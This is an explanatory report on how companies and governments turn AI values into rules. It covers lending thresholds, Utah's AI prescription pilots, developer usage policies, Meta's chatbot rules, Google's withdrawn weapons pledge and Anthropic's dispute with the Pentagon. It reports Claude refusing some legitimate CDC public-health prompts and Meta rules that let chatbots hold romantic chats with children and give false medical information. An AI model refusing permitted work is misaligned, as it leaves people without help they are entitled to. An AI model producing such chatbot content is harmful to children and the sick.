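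If w is 5, the bank should refuse anyone whose chance of default is above one in six. If w is 9, the limit is one in ten, and if w is 19, it is one in twenty. The formula also gives w when the cut-off is known. A bank that refuses everyone with more than a one-in-twenty chance of default is acting as if one default were as bad as 19 wrongful refusals, even if nobody there has thought about it. The bank may only be protecting its profits, but an outsider who knows the cut-off can still ask whether the bank would defend that number.

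#### Choosing w and defending it

Some of the work is factual. The bank can find out what happens to people in the years after a default, and how many of the applicants it refuses then borrow from a more expensive lender. It can also ask borrowers and refused applicants which outcome they would rather have avoided. But no survey will determine how to weigh a lost home against a lost job offer, and the EU's AI Act doesn't contain a value for w either.

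The bank doesn't need an exact value for w to choose between its two models. A manager who thinks w is 8 and another who thinks it is 30 both have reason to support the strict one. They need to agree on w only if the bank wants the best possible cut-off.

There are also good objections to using a single number. A default on £500 is usually much less serious than one on £20,000, so the bank may need different weights for different loans. The sum also doesn't reflect who suffers. If most of the 320 people the strict model wrongly refuses live in the poorer of the bank's two towns, some people will think the refusals are worse, even though the total is the same.

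Others would refuse to add up the harms, because useful loans to other people don't justify a loan that the bank expected to ruin the borrower. The bank could meet this objection by setting a maximum risk for any borrower and using w only to decide about applicants below it. But an adult who understands the risk may want the loan anyway and resent a bank that refuses it for their own good. That is a reason to choose a lower w, provided the bank has explained the risk.

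Whatever the bank chooses, it can publish its reasoning, such as "We consider one default as harmful as eight wrongful refusals, because most of our borrowers have no savings." A debt charity could then check and dispute that claim.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues people's first prescriptions for acne treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the service starts at $4.99 a month and has three stages of review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards. From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes the middle stage as daily reviews covering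 a further 500 patients, which would mean it ends with the 600th.

In the pilot, people turned "do not harm patients" into numbers, and each of the six decisions involved a value judgement.

#### Who could be harmed, and how

The service is for adults whose acne isn't severe. This protects children and people with severe acne, but it also excludes teenagers, who get more acne than anyone else. Utah expects companies to consider such groups. *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, from the Utah Department of Commerce, includes application questions about which vulnerable people could use the product, such as pregnant patients or those who don't speak English, and how it would affect the cost of care and access to it.

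The system can harm patients by prescribing the wrong thing, but without it, other people might get no treatment. Luis Wenus, Nolla's chief executive, emphasises the second harm and contrasts treatment in minutes with "long waits or going without care altogether". A system slightly worse than a dermatologist could still do more good than harm if the alternative is no treatment, but it might not if most of its customers would otherwise have seen a dermatologist. The choice of comparison is partly a value judgement, because it depends on whether the state should judge the system by the care people ought to get or by the care they do get.

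The reviews also define harm by whether a physician would have prescribed the same thing. A physician who looks at a prescription can't tell how the patient's skin will react a month later. Nolla says that licensed clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. Some of the others, fewer than 4 in 100, may have been dangerous, or they may have been cases on which two dermatologists would also differ.

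#### Why 100, and why 500?

A hundred patients are enough to reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If the system chose badly for one patient in ten, the physicians would almost certainly notice. If it made a serious mistake with one patient in 1,000, there would be only about a 10% chance of seeing it happen among the first 100 patients, and about a 39% chance among the first 500. By letting the system work with less supervision after that, the pilot's designers accepted that they might not yet know about rare harms.

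This is easier to accept because the system can prescribe only treatments that go on the skin, and only from pathways that people approved beforehand. Reviewing decisions a day late is also reasonable when a day's use of the wrong cream is unlikely to do lasting damage, though the same delay would be indefensible for insulin.

Utah chose different numbers for an earlier pilot, in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports 250 patients with review in real time and another 1,000 with review afterwards. Renewing a prescription is usually a simpler decision than starting one, but a mistake with a heart drug can be much worse than a mistake with an acne cream. The higher numbers suggest that the designers gave more weight to how bad a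 mistake could be than to how difficult the decision was. All these figures are round, so they were probably sensible compromises rather than calculated results.

Who the patients are matters more than how many there are. Nolla's system bases its choices partly on photographs of faces, so if few of the first 500 patients have dark skin, the reviews may provide little evidence of how well it works for people who do. The 501st patient gets less protection than the first because the designers assume that later patients will be similar to the early ones.

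The value of the weekly check depends on the sample size. If a physician reviews 5 of every 100 prescriptions, a bad one has a 95% chance of not being reviewed. The company can use sampling to detect that the system is getting worse, but sampling does little to protect the individual patient who gets the wrong cream.

#### Who answers for a mistake

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla "fully responsible" for monitoring, running and maintaining the service. Nolla's terms for users may not exclude or limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the system's outputs. Utah has relaxed some of its rules for the company for 12 months, but under the agreement this is not an endorsement, and other laws still apply. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology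 that a state can't waive federal law. She questioned whether the system was a medical device that needed permission from the US Food and Drug Administration.

It is less clear who should have chosen the thresholds. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which negotiates these agreements, belongs to the state's commerce department. The office's director, Zach Boyd, said in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* that redefining who does what in medicine was the department's "core expertise". But in April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter urging the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot at once.

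The officials refused. In their reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), they pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal and that the company had to show consistent safety before moving to the next stage. They added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. They invited the board to examine the results with them and reminded it that its role was advisory.

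Both sides wanted to protect patients. The board feared that the system would renew prescriptions by itself without the necessary clinical oversight. The officials had a good answer for the stage the pilot had reached, but for later stages they relied on a clinician's review soon after each renewal, and then on random samples. Either check could come too late for a patient who had already received a bad prescription. In the Nolla pilot, practising physicians and dermatologists reviewed the design, and the company worked with the medical board before the launch. Their input should improve the thresholds, although the doctors on the board may also have an interest in letting only doctors prescribe.

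### What AI developers require of their customers

A company that builds a medical app or a loan model often uses a general-purpose AI model from another company, and must then follow that company's rules as well as its own. The largest developers all accept that their models shouldn't damage people's health or finances, but they have turned this into different commitments.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid anyone to build or offer AI tools that give other people tailored advice "that requires a license, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". They also forbid customers to suggest that the AI itself holds professional credentials. An earlier version, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, banned the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" more generally. The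 new wording makes it clearer that the rule applies to businesses that offer advice to others, not to someone who asks ChatGPT about their own rash.

OpenAI uses licences to define the risky cases, so it doesn't have to list every kind of dangerous advice. But this makes its rule depend on local law. If a state lets an AI system do something without a licensed professional, as Utah has in its pilot programmes, it may no longer be clear that the advice "requires a license".

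OpenAI separately bars customers from automating high-stakes actions in areas such as medicine, insurance and credit without human review. This would prohibit a bank from letting an OpenAI model approve and refuse loans by itself. The policy doesn't specify when the review must happen or how thorough it must be. An employee who had to review 1,000 applications in an eight-hour day would have less than 30 seconds for each. A bank that took the rule seriously would measure how often its reviewers overturned the model's decisions and, if they never did, find out why.

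Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has some prohibitions that apply to everyone and additional "High-risk Use Case Requirements" for uses with an elevated risk of harm. According to the *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the version that took effect on 12 November clarifies these requirements in areas like health and finance, and adds controls for when Anthropic's model, Claude, takes physical actions by itself.

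An old version of Anthropic's policy required a qualified professional to review any content in a high-risk field before it reached consumers. It also required businesses to tell their customers that AI had helped with the decision or recommendation. OpenAI's current policy has no equivalent general duty of disclosure. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* explains a later change, which limited the high-risk requirements to cases in which consumers see the model's output and excluded dealings between businesses. This could leave out people who are harmed by output they never see. For example, if a company used Claude to write a credit report and sold it to a bank, the applicant could lose the loan because of it.

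Utah's acne pilot shows how far these rules differ in practice. Suppose an app like Nolla used Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, though there is no indication that Nolla itself does. The first 100 prescriptions would satisfy Anthropic's old rule, because a physician approves each one in advance. The next few hundred would break it, because the physician reviews each one only after the patient gets it, but that review might still satisfy OpenAI's rule. Once the physician checks only a sample, most prescriptions get no human review, so the app would probably need an exception from OpenAI, which the company sometimes grants to particular partners.

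Developers also protect themselves with disclaimers, an approach that Bloomberg Government attributes to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Brenda Leong, a lawyer it interviewed, thought users had some responsibility to understand that a chatbot was "definitely not your lawyer, your doctor, or your financial adviser". That is fair when somebody asks a chatbot a casual question. But a disclaimer is a warning about what not to rely on. It contains no promise that the developer could break, so it is not a value commitment. It also leaves users to bear the consequences of trusting a wrong answer. Utah, by contrast, stopped Nolla from using its terms to escape liability for medical harm.

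## What happens when company values conflict with public morality or the state

A company's rules can be precise and still be bad. In August 2025, Reuters revealed that Meta had more than 200 pages of rules for its chatbots. They were far more specific than most published AI principles, but some of them allowed things few parents would accept. Google and Anthropic ran into different problems. Google dropped a public promise about weapons and surveillance, and Anthropic kept limits that the US government wanted it to remove.

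### Meta's chatbot rules

Meta's document "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" covered the Meta AI assistant and the chatbots on the company's social media platforms. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes Reuters as saying that the document defined what staff and contractors "should treat as acceptable chatbot behaviors" when building and training Meta's products.

Meta's rules permitted chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children, generate false medical information and help users argue for a racist claim about intelligence, according to a Reuters story carried by Global News. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

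Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Slashdot's *Meta's AI Rules Have Let Bots Hold 'Sensual' Chats With Kids* (2025) reports that the company removed the passages on children after Reuters asked about them, and called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". This explanation is odd because the document was itself the policy that staff used when training chatbots. Meta probably meant that the passages contradicted a more general policy. If so, the company had two incompatible sets of rules and used the worse one to train its chatbots.

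Senators from both parties objected. Josh Hawley, a Republican, asked who had approved the rules and how long they had been in force. *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (Hawley, 2025) set a deadline of 19 September for Meta to hand over every draft and final version. Ed Markey, a Democrat, had warned Meta in 2023 about the risks of chatbots to young people, and in a new letter he urged the company to keep minors away from its AI chatbots altogether.

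Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School made a different criticism in Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025). Douek distinguished between a platform that lets a user post troubling content and one that produces it. Meta can defend leaving up an offensive post by citing the user's freedom to speak, but that defence is much weaker when Meta's own product writes the same words.

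#### Did the rules fit Meta's values?

Meta said the passages on children went against its declared values. But an employee who trained a chatbot to follow those passages was doing what the company's lawyers, engineers and ethicist had approved. If a company's values are judged by what it does, the chatbots may well have fitted Meta's values until Reuters asked about the passages.

The answer is clearer under shared morality. People with very different religions and politics condemn adults who pursue romance with children, and few of them would probably excuse a company whose product does the same. False medical information is a slightly harder case, since a novelist might want a chatbot to write a quack's sales pitch. It would still be wrong to give the same text to someone who was ill and believed it.

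Under the two-part definition, the rules on children are therefore irresponsible whichever values count, yet several departments approved them. Perhaps nobody read all 200 pages with children in mind, or each department assumed that another had checked. Either way, even a sound definition is no use if the people who apply it don't notice the rules it should exclude. Studies suggest that written values often have little effect on what developers build, but Meta's rules could have done harm because staff followed them.

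Outsiders couldn't help, because the rules were secret. Willison understands why Meta kept them confidential, but he wants companies to publish more such documents. He considers them some of the best evidence of how AI systems are likely to behave. If Meta had published the rules, a parent could have found the passages on children before a journalist did. Publishing the rules might also help people get around them, but a company can publish what its chatbots may say to a child without explaining how it detects attempts to misuse them.

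### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google changed its rules publicly. In 2018 more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter objecting to Project Maven, a Defense Department programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* quotes their demand that Google "draft, publicize and enforce a clear policy" never to build warfare technology. EPIC, an American privacy group, reports in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) that Google did not renew its contract for the project.

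Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, then published a set of AI principles that listed applications the company would not pursue. Data Center Dynamics describes three of them:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people or directly help someone to do so
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

The employees had asked for more than this. A system that plans an army's fuel deliveries is arguably warfare technology, but its main purpose isn't to injure anyone, so the pledge didn't rule it out. Still, the pledge on weapons was a value commitment that Google could be caught breaking, for example if a reporter found it building a guided missile.

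On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025) quotes the replacement, in which Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its AI in line with users' goals, social responsibility and "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

Two executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, defended the new principles in a blog post. They wrote that the technology had evolved since 2018 (TRT World, *Google quietly drops its promise to keep AI out of warfare*, 2025). They also described a "global competition" for leadership in AI (Fortune, 2025) and said democracies should lead, guided by values such as freedom, equality and respect for human rights (AFP in Fortune, 2025). When AFP asked about the abandoned promises, a Google spokesperson referred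 the agency to the blog post, which didn't mention them.

EPIC accused Google of breaking its promise and replacing it with vague language. It is harder to hold Google to the new wording, because nobody outside the company can tell how much oversight is "appropriate". But the new wording also refers to international law and human rights, which are standards Google doesn't control, and this brings it closer to the half of the definition based on shared ideas of right and wrong.

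This change loosened the pledge on weapons more than the one on surveillance. International law allows armies to use many weapons, so a system that guides missiles could comply with the new text. The old pledge on surveillance already depended on international norms, so a system that tracks a government's peaceful critics would be hard to defend under either version.

By June 2026 the Defense Department was testing models from Google, OpenAI and xAI as replacements for Anthropic's Claude on classified military systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The tests don't show that Google has built a weapon, because a military can use a language model for much work that the 2018 pledge would have allowed, such as summarising reports.

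#### Can a company make a system responsible by changing its values?

Suppose Google had finished a lawful missile-guidance system on Monday 3 February 2025. The system would have violated Google's declared values that day but complied with them by Wednesday, because Google changed those values in between. It would kill the same people in either case. If company values were the whole standard, Google could have made the system responsible just by revising its published values.

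The two-part definition doesn't fully solve this problem. Most people probably accept that a country may defend itself with some kinds of weapon. If so, shared morality doesn't rule out every missile-guidance system, and building some of them falls within moral free space. Whether those systems are responsible then depends on Google's values, and the answer changes when the values do. If the values that count are the ones Google practises, editing the page doesn't change the answer by itself, because it then depends on what Google goes on to build.

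Google's defenders can reply that companies should be able to change their minds. A bank might promise never to let AI decide on loans, then reconsider once it has a model whose decisions its staff can explain. It would be silly to hold the bank to a promise that no longer protects anybody.

But a promise can still bind someone whose values have changed. A person who stops caring about punctuality can stop being punctual, unless they have promised to meet a friend at noon. Google's employees had asked for a public policy, and some may have stayed at the company because they got one. When Google dropped the policy, it owed them a reason they could be expected to accept.

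Google's point that the technology has evolved could be a good reason for dropping the old limits, if the company explained which change had made them unnecessary. Competition is a poor reason, because it would excuse a company from almost any promise that costs money. The argument about democracies is better, since it concerns what might happen to people if authoritarian governments had the best military AI. But it supports supplying democracies, and the new wording on oversight doesn't restrict Google's customers to them.

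A company that wanted people to rely on its values could say in advance how it would change them. For example, it could promise to give six months' notice, publish a reason for each change, and keep the existing rules for projects already under way. These commitments would make it harder for the company to drop a promise just as a contract became available.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

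US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts that neither side disputes. Anthropic's policy for the military allowed the use of Claude for analysing foreign intelligence and carrying out offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", the latter meaning roughly machines killing without a person controlling each attack. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

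In autumn 2025 the Defense Department (which also calls itself the Department of War) told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. The order appeared under a heading about clarifying "Responsible AI" and replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". The Department was in effect proposing its own standard for suppliers, that they should not forbid any use the law allows.

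Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the limits on practical grounds. He said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law had not been written to address. Anthropic also argued that removing the limits would "contradict our deeply held values".

Another company with the same test results could accept Amodei's point about reliability whatever its values were. That point would no longer apply if Claude became reliable enough. The argument from values might still apply, but it gives the Department no reason to agree unless the Department shares those values.

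#### How the dispute escalated

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic still refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the limits. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

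Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". His under secretary, Emil Michael, later alleged that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Department to phone them in real time for permission to exceed a limit. Having to call would be a serious problem during an attack. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

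Anthropic stood to lose a lot by refusing. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted evidence that the government's measures would cut Anthropic's 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Refusing despite such a risk is better evidence that a company practises its values than any value statement. However, Anthropic had already given up most of its other restrictions, and the government pointed out that the company's valuation had since risen.

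#### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Anthropic (2026) explained in a brief that the courts were considering separate decisions because the government had made two designations under different laws.

In California, Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it, had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand, and had misused the law on supply-chain risks. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract, which seems inconsistent with suspecting the company of sabotage. But Lin stressed that the Department was free to choose another supplier.

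In Washington, an appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports the majority's view that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations. Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the Department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a risk of this kind.

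The judges disagreed partly about how much the Department had to fear. Lin noted that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the military has it, and that the Department and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. Katsas was concerned with the model's design, which Anthropic controls. Tests make it harder to hide a restriction in a new model, but they can't cover every situation that might arise in a war.

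The dispute was still unresolved in late November 2026. The appeals court's decision lets the Department keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work, while ABC News reported that Lin's ruling also remained in effect. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) argued that the majority had relied on a dictionary although Congress's own words pointed to different threats. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request.

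Both courts were deciding what the government may do to a supplier that insists on limits like Anthropic's, and neither had to decide whether those limits were right.

#### Who should set the limits?

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, thinks elected leaders and the officials who answer to them should make these decisions. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow there, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. In a statement from the institute, he objects to a company becoming part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

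This is a strong argument, because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. A company's limits are also not always good ones. Another supplier might refuse to let the army use its model to evacuate civilians from a country where the supplier had business interests. Someone who defends Anthropic only on the grounds that companies may follow their own values would have to defend that supplier too. A better defence would have to show that Anthropic's particular limits prevent serious wrongs.

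But "veto" is an exaggeration as long as the Department can buy from another supplier. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch, and by June it was testing three alternatives. The word would be more accurate if Claude were the only model capable of the work, or if the military couldn't replace it without endangering an operation.

Accountability to voters is also a weaker argument for surveillance than for most military decisions. Citizens can't easily punish a government for watching them if they don't know about it. If Amodei is right that the law has not caught up with AI, "all lawful uses" could include surveillance that legislators never considered. Congress could settle the matter by writing limits into law or by rejecting them after a public debate. In April, the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) set out issues for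 Congress to consider. Until Congress acts, the Department and its suppliers will keep setting these limits in contracts that most voters never see.

It is hard to know what the public would choose. Former judges, former heads of the armed services, civil liberties groups, technology associations and some employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs for Anthropic in the appeals court, as did Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026). Only the think tank filed one for the government. But people who file briefs are not a representative sample of the public, and some of Anthropic's supporters may have cared more about free speech than about weapons.

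The seven-country survey by Lundgren and Tallberg is better evidence, although it didn't ask about this dispute. Its American participants tended to favour safety over innovation and governments over technology companies. Someone with both views could want strict limits on autonomous weapons and still object to Anthropic setting them.

Shared morality therefore doesn't clearly settle who should decide. Under the two-part definition, Claude with the limits is responsible, because it fits Anthropic's values and most people wouldn't think it wrong for a supplier to offer a product on those terms. Claude without the limits would not be responsible, because it would violate Anthropic's values, even if a rival could responsibly sell the military a similar model. The Department's standard leads to the opposite conclusion in both cases.

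### Which standard should take priority?

A company could resolve such conflicts by giving priority to shared morality, its own values or the law, or by following whichever is strictest. The table applies each rule to the cases. It assumes that shared morality permits some weapons, that there is no shared view of Anthropic's limits, and that a company follows its own values where there is no shared view.

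| Priority rule | Meta's rules on children | A lawful Google weapon before and after February 2025 | Anthropic's two limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared morality first | Forbidden | Forbidden, then allowed | Anthropic keeps them |
| Company values first | Forbidden by declared values, perhaps allowed by practised ones | Forbidden, then allowed | Anthropic keeps them |
| Law first | Depends on the law where the child lives | Allowed both times | Anthropic may ask for them and the Department may refuse |
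| Strictest standard | Forbidden | Forbidden, then allowed | Anthropic keeps them |

Three of the rules lead to a different verdict on the same Google weapon after Google changes its values. The law-first rule avoids this only because it leaves Google's promise out of account. Any order of priority therefore still needs a separate rule about when and how a company may change its values.

Putting company values first is the least attractive rule. It would let Meta choose whether to judge its chatbots by the values it declares or the ones it practises, and a lender that sincerely believes in exploiting careless borrowers would count as acting responsibly.

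"Law first" can mean that a company must never break the law, or that it must never refuse to do what the law allows. Hardly anyone would object to the first as a general rule. The Department wanted its suppliers to follow the second, which would be a poor rule for other companies. A bank, for example, would have to offer every lawful loan, including those it expected to ruin the borrower.

Following the strictest standard works well when all the standards only forbid things, but it isn't always the safest choice, because a refusal can also do harm. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem. A restriction that is sensible for the general public can presumably obstruct public health workers.

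Following the strictest rule also doesn't resolve cases where standards conflict outright, as privacy and anti-discrimination rules can. If Hegseth had used the Defense Production Act, the law might have required Anthropic to supply Claude for uses that its values prohibited. He used the designation instead, so Anthropic never had to choose between obeying such an order and keeping its limits.

Putting shared morality first is the best of the four options, provided it overrides the other standards only where people clearly agree. This rules out Meta's rules on children without assuming that people everywhere agree about autonomous weapons. Where there is no clear agreement, a company should obey the law and may add limits of its own. People outside the company need to be able to see its rules, because staff may approve rules that clearly violate shared morality, as Meta's did.

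This ranking puts the law above Anthropic's values if a government ever compels the company to supply its model. That seems right when people reasonably disagree about the use and the company can challenge the order in court. If a company's values came first even then, any supplier could override a legislature by citing its convictions. But it would be wrong to obey an order to help torture prisoners, because shared morality forbids torture whatever the law requires.
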